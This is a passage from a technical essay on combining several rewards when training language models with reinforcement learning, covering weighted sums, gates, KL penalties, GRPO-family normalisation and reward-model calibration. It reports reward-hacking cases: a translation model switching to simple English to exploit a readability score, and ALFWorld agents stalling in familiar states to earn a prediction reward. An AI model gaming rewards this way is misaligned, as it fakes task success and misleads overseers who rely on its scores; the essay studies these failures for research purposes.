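Only the last column ranks the partial answer first. To select this compromise, the designer therefore has to use a non-linear formula and apply it to each response rather than to the averages. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves more generally that if a rule always ranks better averages higher, its best policy can be a mixture of deterministic policies, at most as many as there are objectives. Here, multiplying the averages leads to a mixture of full answers and refusals. OpenAI's safe-completion reward multiplies the scores of each response, so it corresponds to the last column.

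A constraint on average safety has the same weakness as the other rules that use averages. If the designer requires an average safety score of at least 0.5, the policy that always gives the partial answer fails, but the half-and-half policy passes even though half of its responses are dangerous.

A designer can also favour compromises by transforming the scores before adding them. If we take the square root of each score first, the equally weighted averages are 0.5 for the full answer, 0.5 for the refusal and 0.63 for the partial answer, which now scores highest. The square root makes an improvement from 0 to 0.4 worth more than one from 0.4 to 1. Economists model risk aversion in a similar way. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of a policy that reliably earns 5 and another that earns either 11 or nothing with equal probability. The gamble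 has the higher average, 5.5, but the average of its square roots is 1.66, compared with 2.24 for the reliable policy.

Skalse and Abate prove that rewards given separately for each step generally cannot express this kind of risk aversion. A designer can still apply a square root or a product to the scores of a finished response, because the whole response then receives a single reward.

### What the KL penalty changes

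So far, the best policy has been free to abandon the starting model completely. With a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy has a simple formula:

probability of response y = (starting probability of y) × exp(R(y) / β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, call this policy π*. For any policy π, the penalised reward equals β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is highest, at zero, when π equals π*. *On Multi-objective Policy Optimization as a Tool for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives a formula of this kind for a weighted sum, with the weighted total inside the exponential.

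Suppose the starting model gives the three responses equal probability and β is 0.1. With equal weights of 0.5, the rewards are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, so the exponentials are e⁵, e⁵ and e⁴. With the product, the exponentials are e⁰, e⁰ and e¹·⁶. The table shows the resulting policies and their averages.

| Reward | Full answer | Refusal | Partial answer | Average score on each objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
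| None (starting model) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Product | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| Product, times 2 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.92 | 0.41 |

The weighted sum halves the share of partial answers from its starting value of a third. No other positive weights would raise the share above a third, whatever the value of β. This is because at least one of the other two responses always has a higher total than the partial answer, and its probability relative to the partial answer rises by more than the remaining response's can fall.

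Training on the product makes the partial answer the most common response, but lowers the model's average scores on both objectives. An evaluation that reported only averages would therefore rank the product-trained model below the weighted-sum model, although 29% of the product-trained model's responses fail an objective completely, compared with 84% of the weighted-sum model's.

Doubling the product does not change the ranking of the responses, but it raises the share of partial answers from 71% to 92%. Halving β would have the same effect. When an experiment compares two combination rules at the same β, the results can therefore differ because of the size of the rewards rather than the formula.

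The penalty also removes the sudden jump between full answers and refusals. Each set of weights now has one best policy, which changes smoothly as the weights change. With a weight of 0.51 on helpfulness, the model writes the full answer 46% of the time instead of always. Lu and colleagues recommend adding a term with this property to the reward for the same reason.

### Why evenly spaced weights give uneven results

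Smooth changes can still be very uneven. The next table uses the same three responses, uniform start and β = 0.1, but varies the weight on helpfulness, with the remaining weight on safety.

| Weight on helpfulness | Average helpfulness | Average safety |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 0.6 | 0.83 | 0.15 |
| 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| 0.8 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The first step of 0.1 lowers safety by a third of a point, and the last lowers it by less than a hundredth. A weight of about 0.55 would produce a model with average helpfulness between 0.48 and 0.83. A developer who tried only weights of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 would find no such model and might conclude that a weighted sum cannot produce one.

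Das and Dennis explain the unevenness by the slope of the front. At the point a weighted sum selects, the slope matches the ratio of the weights. Where the front is nearly straight, the slope hardly changes over a long distance, so a small change in the weights moves the result a long way. Where the front bends sharply, many weights give almost the same result. Evenly spaced results can therefore require very unevenly spaced weights.

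Jiang and colleagues calculate how fast the result moves along the front as the weight changes. For a single prompt and a KL-penalised policy, with the penalty counted as part of each objective, the speed is

(1/β) × √(w² + (1 − w)²) × variance of (r₁ − r₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores and the variance is taken over the model's responses. The square root only varies between 0.71 and 1. The result therefore moves fastest when the model still writes some responses that favour one objective and some that favour the other. Once nearly all its responses are of one kind, changing the weight has little effect. A smaller β also makes the trade-off more sensitive, other things being equal.

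SURF starts with evenly spaced weights. As training continues, it repeatedly measures the distances between the results and chooses new weights to even out the gaps. In the Reddit experiment, the largest gap between neighbouring results was 5.9 times the smallest with evenly spaced weights and 2.9 times with SURF. The second ratio is very noisy, with a standard deviation of 5.4 across batches of 64 prompts. A steadier measure, the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their mean, fell from 0.65 to 0.30. SURF is mainly useful to a developer who wants several models with different trade-offs, but it also shows why a few hand-picked weights are a poor test of what a weighted sum can do.

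### When a large weight can imitate strict priority

A weighted sum can rank responses by strict priority, as in Microsoft AI's mathematics reward, if each step in the first objective outweighs everything the others can add. Smaller steps require a larger weight. If helpfulness ranges from 0 to 1 and has a weight of 1, and safety goes up in steps of 0.1, the weight on safety has to be above 10. With steps of 0.01, it has to be above 100.

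*Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems* (2025) states a general version for linear programs, which are optimisation problems with linear objectives and constraints. A strict priority order has the same solutions as a weighted sum whose weights are powers of a sufficiently large number N. For three objectives and N = 100, the weights would be 10,000, 100 and 1. How large N must be can depend on the details of the problem, so a designer may not know it in advance.

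No finite weight is enough to match strict priority if the front curves smoothly all the way to its end. Suppose the front of average scores is a quarter of a circle, h² + s² = 1. Strict priority for safety gives s = 1 and h = 0. Maximizing a weighted sum with weight 10 on safety and 1 on helpfulness gives s = 0.995 and h = 0.10. Raising the weight brings the result closer to strict priority but never reaches it, because near the end of the curve a tiny loss of safety allows a much larger gain in helpfulness. *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC* (2026) finds a similar divide in control systems that plan ahead. It constructs suitable finite weights for penalties that grow in proportion to a violation and rules them out for penalties that grow with its square. A squared penalty is almost flat near zero, so a small violation adds very little penalty.

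A KL penalty also prevents strict priority from holding exactly, because the formula above gives some probability to every response the starting model could write. The difference can be negligible in practice. If a safe and an unsafe response are equally helpful and equally likely under the starting model, a yes-or-no safety score with weight 1 and β = 0.1 leaves the unsafe one with a probability of about 1 in 22,000.

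A single reward can reproduce a rule's best policy more easily than its full ranking of policies. Skalse and Abate prove that if any single reward ranks policies in the same order as a rule based on their average scores, then some weighted sum of the original rewards does so too. Except in trivial cases, no single reward can match the ranking given by strict priority, or by a rule that maximises one objective once another has reached a threshold. Suppose safety has strict priority over helpfulness, and helpfulness has a weight of 1. If one policy is safer than another by 0.01 on average but less helpful by 0.5, the weight on safety has to be above 50 to rank it first. If it is safer by only 0.001, the weight has to be above 500. Randomised policies can make the difference in safety as small as we like, so no weight is large enough for every pair. Skalse and Abate argue that the full ranking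 matters because training rarely finds the best policy, and the reward has to rank the imperfect ones it does find.

The lexicographic method of Skalse and colleagues avoids the limits of fixed weights by changing the weights during training. Each update still follows a weighted combination of the objectives, but the weight on a high-priority objective rises if its score drops below the level already reached. They prove that, under technical conditions, the method converges to a policy that respects the priority order, at least locally and up to a small error. The method does not guarantee safety during training.

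Their experiments also show what can happen when the first objective is too hard. In one simulation, a car had to cross a busy junction, and avoiding collisions had priority over reaching the destination. All the algorithms they tested, including their own, had about as many collisions as a car that acted at random, but learned to reach the destination more often. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully. For a safety objective the result is mixed, because the car improved at the less important task without becoming safer. A gate would instead reward arrival only on trips without collisions.

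### The claim that scalar rewards erase non-negotiable values

Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, argue that reducing several values to one reward allows any of them to be traded away, so a high enough score for usefulness can offset a severe violation of safety. They also argue that a weighted sum cannot recover policies in non-convex parts of the front. They call for keeping the values separate and imposing strict priorities or constraints where a value must not be traded away.

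Bao and colleagues do not mention that the point about non-convex parts fails for average scores when all randomised policies are allowed. It holds for single responses and may hold for models with shared parameters.

Their point about offsetting is correct for only some weighted sums. If helpfulness has an upper limit, a large enough penalty prevents offsetting within a single response. If the helpfulness score comes from a reward model with no such limit, any fixed penalty can turn out too small. The objection also applies to weighted sums more than to scalar rewards in general, since OpenAI's product rule yields a single number but doesn't let helpfulness offset a severe violation.

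Bao and colleagues support their wider argument with a pilot test of four models on 91 prompts that involved conflicting values, disagreement between groups or missing information. Only 13.7% of the responses handled these difficulties as the researchers wanted. The test didn't compare models trained with different combination rules, so it cannot show that scalar rewards caused the failures.

Their concern is stronger for whole policies than for single responses, and for policies it also applies to gates. Suppose a gate gives a safe response its helpfulness score and gives a violation zero. A policy that never violates the rules and has an average helpfulness of 0.6 gets an average reward of 0.6. A policy that violates them in 1% of its responses and averages 0.7 in the rest gets 0.693, which is higher. A model that could adjust its response to each prompt independently could remove the violations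 and keep the extra helpfulness, but shared parameters may prevent this. Changing the reward for a violation from 0 to −10 would lower the second policy's average reward to 0.593, below the first's, but a policy with rarer violations could still get a higher reward than the first.

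## How the training algorithm changes the weights

The mathematical results in the previous section concern the best policy for a given reward. Training approaches that policy through many small updates. Each update's effect on an objective depends on the objective's weight and on how its score varies among the model's current responses. A designer can therefore give two rewards equal weights and still get a model that mostly pursues one of them.

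### What one update does to each objective

Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, derive a rule for the effect of a small update. They consider an idealised step that maximises the combined score s, minus a KL penalty for moving away from the current policy p. The result has the same exponential form as the KL-penalised policy in the previous section:

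new probability of y = p(y) × exp(η s(y)) / Z

where η is the step size. When η is small, exp(ηs) is about 1 + ηs and Z is about 1 + η E[s], so

new probability of y ≈ p(y) × (1 + η (s(y) − E[s])).

Multiplying by the score for objective m and adding up over all responses gives the change in that objective's average:

change in E[r_m] ≈ η × (E[r_m s] − E[r_m] E[s]) = η × Cov(r_m, s).

To first order, an objective improves if its score has a positive covariance with the combined score and declines if the covariance is negative. With many prompts, the change depends on the average of the covariances within each prompt.

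Suppose the model gives two responses to a question, each half the time. One is correct but long, with scores of 1 for correctness and 0.2 for brevity. The other is wrong but brief, with scores of 0 and 1. If the weights are 1 on correctness and 1.5 on brevity, the totals are 1.3 and 1.5. With two responses, the covariance is the product of their probabilities and the differences in r_m and s. For correctness this is 0.25 × 1 × (−0.2) = −0.05, and for brevity it is 0.25 × (−0.8) × (−0.2) = +0.04. With η = 0.5, the rule predicts that average correctness will fall by 0.025, from 0.5 to 0.475. The exact exponential update gives the same figure to three decimal places.

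For a weighted sum, the covariance has two parts:

Cov(r_m, s) = w_m Var(r_m) + the sum of w_j Cov(r_m, r_j) over the other objectives.

Only the second part can be negative. For correctness, it never outweighs the first part if every correct answer has a higher total reward than every wrong one, as in Microsoft AI's mathematics reward. Correctness then has a positive covariance with the total reward on any prompt where the model gives both right and wrong answers.

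The rule explains some of the declines that Lu and Jiang observed when they trained small models on weighted sums. On an instruction-following dataset, the covariance for helpfulness was close to zero on average and negative on 42% of prompts. Helpfulness ended 0.04 below its starting value, with a standard deviation of 0.03 across three runs, while the score for following constraints rose by 0.19. But on mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 0.50 and then fell to 0.36, even though its covariance was negative on almost no prompts.

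This mismatch is more likely to come from something the derivation leaves out than from the rule covering only a single step, which is Lu and Jiang's explanation. If every small step brought a gain, the gains should add up. Possible causes include parameters shared between prompts, steps that are too large for the approximation, and differences between the training and test problems.

### Rewards that vary more count for more

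The term w_m Var(r_m) gives more influence to rewards with a wide spread. GRPO's update depends on the advantage, so a reward's influence depends on how closely it correlates with the advantage. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) prove in *MO-GRPO* that, for uncorrelated rewards in a large group, this correlation equals the reward's standard deviation divided by that of the total reward. If two such rewards have equal weights and standard deviations of 1 and 5, the standard deviation of the total is √26, or about 5.1. The correlations are therefore 0.20 and 0.98, and the first reward has little influence on training.

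A reward's spread also changes as the model learns. A reward that is either 0 or 1 has a standard deviation of 0.5 if half of the responses get a 1, 0.22 if 95% do and zero if all of them do. The same weight can therefore have a strong effect early in training and almost none later.

Ichihara and colleagues trained three models, each with about 3 billion parameters, to translate English into Japanese, using the sum of an accuracy reward and a readability reward. When they trained a Llama model with GRPO, readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the model stopped writing Japanese and paraphrased the text in simple English, which scored 0.99 for readability. When they normalised each reward separately, readability rose only to 0.69, but accuracy reached 0.66. A judge model preferred these translations to the original model's 69% of the time,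 compared with 36% for the GRPO-trained model's translations.

The readability score also contributed to the problem, because English text received almost full marks. Separate normalisation reduced the benefit of exploiting this loophole but did not close it. The results for the other two models were milder. The judge preferred their GRPO-trained versions to the originals, but preferred the versions trained with separate normalisation to the originals by a wider margin.

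A reward can have a wide spread without carrying much information. In a simulation with 50 possible actions, Ichihara and colleagues built three rewards from the same underlying values but added noise with standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. GRPO learned slowly or not at all from the two less noisy rewards because the noisiest one dominated the total.

### Small rewards on prompts where the main reward ties

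After adding the rewards, GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's totals. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) shows that changing this divisor doesn't change the direction of the update for a single prompt, because it multiplies every advantage in the group by the same number. The trade-off between rewards on that prompt therefore stays the same, but the prompt counts for more or less relative to others.

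*Plan-R1* (2025), a paper on trajectory planning, describes the division as a hidden weight of 1/σ on each group and notes that it can distort training when reward sizes reflect priorities. If the penalty is 10 for a collision and 0.1 for a jerky movement, a group of plans that differ only in comfort produces advantages as large as those from a group in which some plans crash.

The division can cancel a weight completely. Suppose the reward is correctness plus 0.01 × brevity, with both scored 0 or 1. On a prompt where only some of the answers are correct, brevity barely affects the advantages. But if all four answers are correct and two are brief, the totals are 1.01, 1.01, 1 and 1, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, the same as they would be with a weight of 1 on brevity.

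The same thing happens when all four answers are wrong, so the update strongly favours short wrong answers. Gating the brevity reward on correctness would prevent this, because every wrong answer would earn 0. It would not change the result when all four answers are correct, because they all pass the gate.

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, shows how much damage a small reward can do in this way. Wang trained language-model agents on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based simulation, where success earned 10 and failure 0. A dense shaping reward, meaning a small reward at every step to speed up learning, paid the agent for improving its predictions of what it would observe next. If every attempt in a group fails, the total reward for attempt i is a constant plus λsᵢ, where sᵢ is the accumulated prediction score and λ its coefficient. The advantage is then

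λ(sᵢ − mean of s) / (λ × standard deviation of s) = (sᵢ − mean of s) / standard deviation of s

and λ has disappeared. A penalty for invalid actions also varied within these groups, so the cancellation is complete only when the prediction reward dominates the spread.

A model with 4 billion parameters succeeded on 49.5% of validation tasks without the prediction reward. With that reward, the success rate fell to 1% or less, whether the coefficient was 0.1, 0.03 or 0.01. The agent learned to predict its observations perfectly by staying in familiar situations until time ran out.

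| Training run | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GRPO, no prediction reward | 49.5% |
| GRPO with prediction reward | 1.0% |
| The same, ignoring groups in which every attempt failed | 39.6% |
| The same as the second row, without dividing by the standard deviation | 51.6% |
| No prediction reward and no division | 52.6% |

Most of these figures come from single runs, so small differences mean little. The collapse is far too large to be noise, however, and it also occurred in models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. Removing the division made the prediction reward harmless but not useful. Giving the reward only to successful attempts would also have removed it from groups where every attempt failed, but its purpose was to give the agent something to learn from before it succeeded.

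Dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies noise even without a shaping reward. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the error in a prompt's estimated update has a lower bound inversely proportional to the variance of the prompt's rewards.

### Normalising each reward before adding

Liu and colleagues, at Nvidia, criticise GRPO's normalisation for a different reason, which is that it can give the same advantages to different reward totals. Suppose a model writes two responses and each can earn two rewards of 0 or 1. If the totals are 0 and 1, the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, the advantages are the same, although the better response earns both rewards instead of one.

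GDPO normalises each reward within the group, adds the results using the chosen weights, and then normalises across the whole batch of prompts. Before that last step, totals of 0 and 2 give advantages of −1.41 and +1.41, while totals of 0 and 1 still give −0.71 and +0.71, so a prompt with the first pair of totals counts twice as much as one with the second. GRPO without division by the standard deviation would produce the same ratio, with advantages of ±1 and ±0.5.

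Liu and colleagues also want to distinguish between responses that earn the same total in different ways. Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) extend this argument in *BalCapRL* to continuous scores, which they use to train image-captioning models. They prove that, if the competing responses are held fixed, GRPO assigns the same advantage to all reward vectors with the same weighted total. A designer who chooses a weighted sum has declared those responses equally good, so this isn't a defect in itself.

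GDPO breaks such ties only when the rewards have different spreads on the prompt. In the first section's example of four mathematics answers, correctness and brevity have the same spread, so with equal weights GDPO still gives both the correct long answer and the wrong brief one an advantage of zero. With equal weights, it also gives advantages of zero to three responses whose rewards are (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), although Liu and colleagues use this example and say the advantages are non-zero. The normalised rewards are (0.58, 0.58, −1.15) and (−0.58, −0.58, 1.15), which add up to zero for every response.

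The practical case for GDPO rests on experiments. In one, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, to call software tools. One reward scored the correctness of the calls from −3 to 3, and another scored the format as 0 or 1. The table gives averages over five runs on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a test of tool use.

| Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
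| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

The gains were smaller with a 3-billion-parameter model. Accuracy rose from 39.2% with GRPO to 40.9% with GDPO, and the rate of correctly formatted responses rose from 81.6% to 82.2%.

Liu and colleagues interpret the 0% as a sign of unstable training. Another possible explanation is that when responses to a prompt differ only in format, their rewards differ only slightly, and GRPO's division scales these differences up to match those on other prompts. Without the division, these prompts change the weights much less than prompts where the correctness reward varies by several points. The division may therefore have helped this model learn the format, even though it ruined Wang's agents. It amplified a small reward in both experiments, but Wang's agents could earn theirs by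 avoiding the task.

GDPO's advantage over GRPO may also come from putting the two rewards on the same scale, which a larger weight on the format reward could have done too. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues, 2026) reports a test that fits this explanation. They trained a model of the same family and size on tool calls, but both rewards ranged from 0 to 1. GDPO and GRPO reached almost the same average training reward, 0.985 and 0.986. The two experiments also differ in other ways, including the batch size and a gate on the format reward, so the comparison is only suggestive.

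### The price of separate normalisation

GDPO divides each reward by its own standard deviation, which changes the rewards' relative weights from one prompt to the next. Before the batch step, the GDPO advantage is the sum of w_k(r_k − mean of r_k)/σ_k, where σ_k is the standard deviation of reward k on that prompt. Olaleye and colleagues point out that the weight acting on reward k is therefore w_k/σ_k.

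When rewards are 0 or 1 and groups are small, the relative weights change only slightly. With four responses, any nonzero standard deviation is either 0.50 or 0.58, computed with the group size minus one in the denominator. The change can be greater in larger groups. If one of 16 answers is correct and eight are brief, correctness counts about twice as much relative to brevity as the designer specified. Brevity gains the same advantage if eight are correct and 15 are brief.

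Continuous rewards can cause more trouble. Suppose two of four answers are correct, and the four brevity scores are 0.70, 0.70, 0.71 and 0.71. After normalisation, a difference of 0.01 in brevity is as large as the difference between a right answer and a wrong one, so only the chosen weights can make one count more than the other. Olaleye and colleagues suspect that this made GDPO learn from noise in their experiments, where the length reward, when earned, ranged only from 0.61 to about 0.76.

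Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*, report much worse results for GDPO. They trained models at Alibaba on mathematics problems, with one reward for accuracy and another for staying within a length limit. With a 4-billion-parameter model, GDPO reached an average accuracy of 13.4%, compared with 39.0% for a weighted sum under GRPO and 25.8% before training. With an 8-billion-parameter model, GDPO reached 14.7% and the weighted sum reached 46.3%. Nearly all of GDPO's responses met the length limit.

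Separate normalisation was probably not the cause, because a method in the same experiment that normalises each reward separately but leaves out GDPO's batch step reached 38.8% with the smaller model. The batch step, or a problem with how it worked in this setup, is a more likely explanation. Yet Liu and colleagues found that leaving out the batch step sometimes prevented training from converging, and their own mathematics experiments, covered in the section on smaller weights and gates, favoured GDPO. Jiang and colleagues' results on tool use were mixed. GDPO was about 1.7 percentage points more accurate than the weighted sum with both models they tested, but the larger model followed the required format less often.

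DVAO, the method that Jiang and colleagues propose, multiplies each weight by the reward's standard deviation again. This cancels GDPO's division, and the advantage becomes

sum of w_k(r_k − mean of r_k) / sum of w_kσ_k.

DVAO has the same numerator as GRPO with a weighted sum, so on any one prompt the two methods make the same trade-off between rewards. DVAO's divisor is larger unless the rewards are perfectly correlated. When two rewards conflict and nearly cancel, GRPO magnifies the small difference that remains, while DVAO leaves it small. DVAO raised accuracy on the mathematics problems from 39.0% to 42.2% with the smaller model and from 46.3% to 47.5% with the larger one.

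Hu and colleagues also keep GRPO's numerator. GRPO's divisor depends on the covariances between rewards, so one reward with large scores can dominate it. In their example with three rewards, a single reward accounts for 91% of the variance. CorrGRPO replaces the covariances with correlations, which do not depend on the size of the scores. On four programming benchmarks, it improved the average pass rate over GRPO by 0.8 to 4.2 percentage points, depending on model size. GDPO stayed within 0.2 points of GRPO at three of the four model sizes and was 1.6 points better than GRPO at the largest.

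The next table compares these formulas when correctness has a weight of 1 and brevity a weight of 0.01. Each figure is the difference in advantage between a brief correct answer and a long correct one in a group of four answers. In the first column, the group contains one brief correct answer, one long correct answer, one brief wrong answer, and one long wrong answer.

| Method | One answer of each kind | All correct, two brief | All correct, brevity scores of 0.70 and 0.71 |
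|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.02 | 2 | 2 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| GDPO, before the batch step | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| DVAO | 0.02 | 2 | 2 |
| CorrGRPO | 0.007 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

When all the answers are correct, neither the weight on brevity nor the size of the difference in brevity affects training under GRPO or DVAO. Under GDPO, only the weight does. Under the other two methods, both do. This is closest to what the designer specified, but it can leave a small reward too weak for the model to learn from, as with the format reward in Liu and colleagues' test.

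A harmful reward can still reduce performance when the training algorithm preserves its intended weight. Wang also tried normalising the prediction reward separately, as GDPO does. The agents no longer collapsed, but their success rates in the final evaluation were 28% and 32% in two runs, lower than those of agents trained without that reward.

These methods all give every token in a response the same advantage. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, argue that this wastes information, because a format check may concern only a few tokens. Their method computes the model's next-token probabilities for a response twice, with and without the information that a reward's checker uses, and assigns more of that reward's advantage to the tokens whose probabilities differ most. In their tests on database queries, instruction following and tool calls, models trained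 this way learned faster and performed better than models trained with the comparison methods.

### Rewards that rise and fall together

Even when all rewards have the same spread, correlation between them changes the effect of the weights. Suppose two normalised rewards have weights of 1 and 0.3 and a correlation of 0.8. The first reward's covariance with the total is 1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 1.24, and the second's is 0.3 + 1 × 0.8 = 1.10. Under Lu and Jiang's rule, an update therefore improves the two rewards almost equally despite their very different weights, because the variation they share enters the total through both rewards.

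Olaleye and colleagues express this by replacing the rewards with uncorrelated components, each as close as possible to one of the original rewards. In the example, the weighted sum gives these components weights of 1.03 and 0.72 instead of 1 and 0.3. Whether this is a distortion depends on what the designer meant the weights to express. If they express the value of each raw reward, correlation needs no correction, and adding the rewards before normalising them preserves the weights. If they should apply to what is distinctive about each reward, the sum has to change.

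Their method, WAS-PO, takes the second view and applies the chosen weights to the uncorrelated components, a step that statisticians call whitening. Translated back to the original normalised rewards, weights a and b become

- v₁ = (a + b) / (2√(1 + ρ)) + (a − b) / (2√(1 − ρ))
- v₂ = (a + b) / (2√(1 + ρ)) − (a − b) / (2√(1 − ρ))

where ρ is the correlation and a is the larger weight. As ρ approaches 1, the last term grows without limit, so v₂ can become negative. Setting v₂ below zero and squaring both sides gives the condition

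ρ > 2ab / (a² + b²).

For weights of 1.0 and 0.3, the threshold is a correlation of 0.55. Above it, the method trains the model to lower the second reward, although the designer gave it a positive weight. At a correlation of 0.98, the weights become 2.94 and −2.01. If the original weights are equal, the threshold is 1, so no reversal occurs.

Olaleye and colleagues observed this reversal on school mathematics problems. They gated the format reward on correctness, so it was 1 only for correct answers in the right format. Most correct answers had the right format, so the two rewards had a correlation of about 0.98 early in training. WAS-PO then gave the highest advantages to correct answers in the wrong format, and the average format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 while accuracy kept rising. With GDPO, both rewards rose. Gating can therefore undermine a later step in the algorithm by making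 the auxiliary reward resemble the primary one.

The results on tool calls were mixed. In the table, the training reward is the weighted total averaged over the whole run, so it can't be compared between rows. Held-out accuracy is the accuracy on prompts the model did not see in training.

| Number of rewards | Training reward, GDPO | Training reward, WAS-PO | Held-out accuracy, GDPO | Held-out accuracy, WAS-PO |
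|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.985 | 0.970 | 0.474 | 0.457 |
| 3 | 1.089 | 1.130 | 0.446 | 0.438 |
| 4 | 1.257 | 1.306 | 0.516 | 0.486 |

WAS-PO had a higher training reward than GDPO in all seven pairs of runs with three rewards and in all three pairs with four. It did not improve held-out accuracy in any setting. The difference in held-out accuracy with three rewards was small enough to be chance, and the figures for four rewards come from only two runs per method. Plain GRPO matched or exceeded GDPO's held-out accuracy with two and four rewards.

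Whitening may not be responsible for the higher training rewards either. WAS-PO also normalises rewards across the batch, whereas GDPO first normalises them within each prompt's group. Olaleye and colleagues tested these two changes separately only in the setting with two rewards. There, WAS-PO scored lower than GDPO, and a version without whitening scored slightly lower still, so the batch normalisation probably caused most of the shortfall. They recommend merging rewards that nearly duplicate each other, or leaving them unwhitened, although the settings in which WAS-PO raised the training reward contained such rewards.

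## Studies of reward models: whether the scores can be added or compared with a threshold

A reward model trained on human comparisons produces scores with no fixed zero point. A designer can add such scores, but a fixed threshold on them means little without separate calibration. Normalising the scores changes their scale but cannot add information they lack.

### Scores without a zero point

The standard reward model described in the first section is a Bradley–Terry model, named after the two statisticians who published it in 1952. It converts the difference x between two scores into a probability with the function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), so a lead of 2 points means an 88% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring response. Training compares only responses to the same prompt, so adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores changes no prediction, even if the constant differs between prompts.

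Suppose response X scores 1.0 for helpfulness and −0.5 for safety, and response Y scores 0.2 for helpfulness and 1.5 for safety. A second safety model might score both responses 3 points higher and fit the human comparisons equally well.

| | Original safety scores | Safety scores plus 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that people find Y safer than X | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Helpfulness + safety | X 0.5, Y 1.7 | X 3.5, Y 4.7 |
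| Helpfulness if safety is at least 0, otherwise 0 | X 0, Y 0.2 | X 1.0, Y 0.2 |

Y scores 1.2 points higher than X under the weighted sum in both cases, and GRPO removes the constant when it subtracts the group's mean. Under the gate, Y scores higher with the first safety model and X scores higher with the second. Multiplying the two scores reverses the ranking in the same way.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) therefore recommends an extra calibration step before using such scores for safety gating. A developer could label some responses as safe or unsafe and measure the error rate at each possible threshold, as Meta did for Llama 2's threshold of 0.15. But if the constants vary a lot between prompts, no single threshold will separate safe from unsafe responses well.

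Differences between scores do have a fixed meaning. One extra point multiplies the odds that people prefer a response by e, or about 2.7, so the weights in a sum determine how the odds on one quality trade off against the odds on another. But the odds may reflect raters' habits. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) points out that a habitual preference for concise answers can fit a Bradley–Terry model perfectly and still reverse the ranking raters would give after careful thought.

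### Measuring scores from a reference answer

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, supply a zero point by choosing a reference answer for each prompt. They replace each score r with

u = log σ(r − r_ref)

where r_ref is the reference answer's score. The constant cancels, and σ(r − r_ref) is the probability that people would prefer the response to the reference. Wang and colleagues call a response "good" on some quality if people would prefer it in this way.

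Adding the transformed scores for two qualities gives log p₁ + log p₂ = log(p₁p₂). If people judge the two qualities of a given response independently, p₁p₂ is the probability that it is good on both, so the sum acts like a logical "and". With a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy multiplies each response's starting probability by (p₁p₂)^(1/β), up to a normalising constant. Adding the transformed scores is therefore close to using the product rule.

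Wang and colleagues give an example with two responses, here called P and Q.

| | Probability good on A | Probability good on B | Sum of raw scores above reference | Probability good on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.90 | 0.90 | 4.39 | 0.81 |
| Q | 0.45 | 0.99 | 4.39 | 0.45 |

P and Q have the same raw sum because Q's higher score on B offsets its lower score on A. With β = 1, using the transformed sum raises the ratio of P's probability to Q's to 1.8 times its value in the starting model. The slope of u is 1 − p, so a small improvement in Q's score on A adds 55 times as much to the transformed sum as an equal improvement on B.

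The transformation also reduces the incentive to raise scores that are already high. Suppose one response beats the reference 99% of the time and another beats it 99.9% of the time. Training on the raw score increases the probability of the second response relative to the first by a factor of 10, while training on the transformed score increases it by a factor of 1.01. A reward model is unlikely to measure such a small difference in quality reliably.

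Wang and colleagues trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 with one reward model for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, each with 220 million parameters. They compared the transformed sum with the best of nine weighted sums of the raw scores. A response counted as a win if a larger reward model scored it above the starting model's median on both qualities. The transformed sum won more often at every distance from the starting model. Close to the starting model, where reward hacking is rare, Wang and colleagues credit the "and" effect for the gain. Farther away, the weighted sum's win rate fell and the gap widened, so much of the gain there probably came from limiting high scores. The larger reward model was trained on the same human comparisons as the smaller ones, so it may share some of their errors.

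In a further test, on helpfulness alone, Wang and colleagues used a fixed reference score of 0 for every prompt, and the model did worse than with raw scores. This may be because the scores have no natural zero point, but 0 may also have been too high or too low a standard. Subtracting a separate reference for each prompt without applying the log-sigmoid made no difference, as expected mathematically.

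### When a higher score means worse text

A reward model is only a proxy for quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured how far a policy can raise a single reward model's score before true quality starts to fall. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied the same question for combined rewards in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*.

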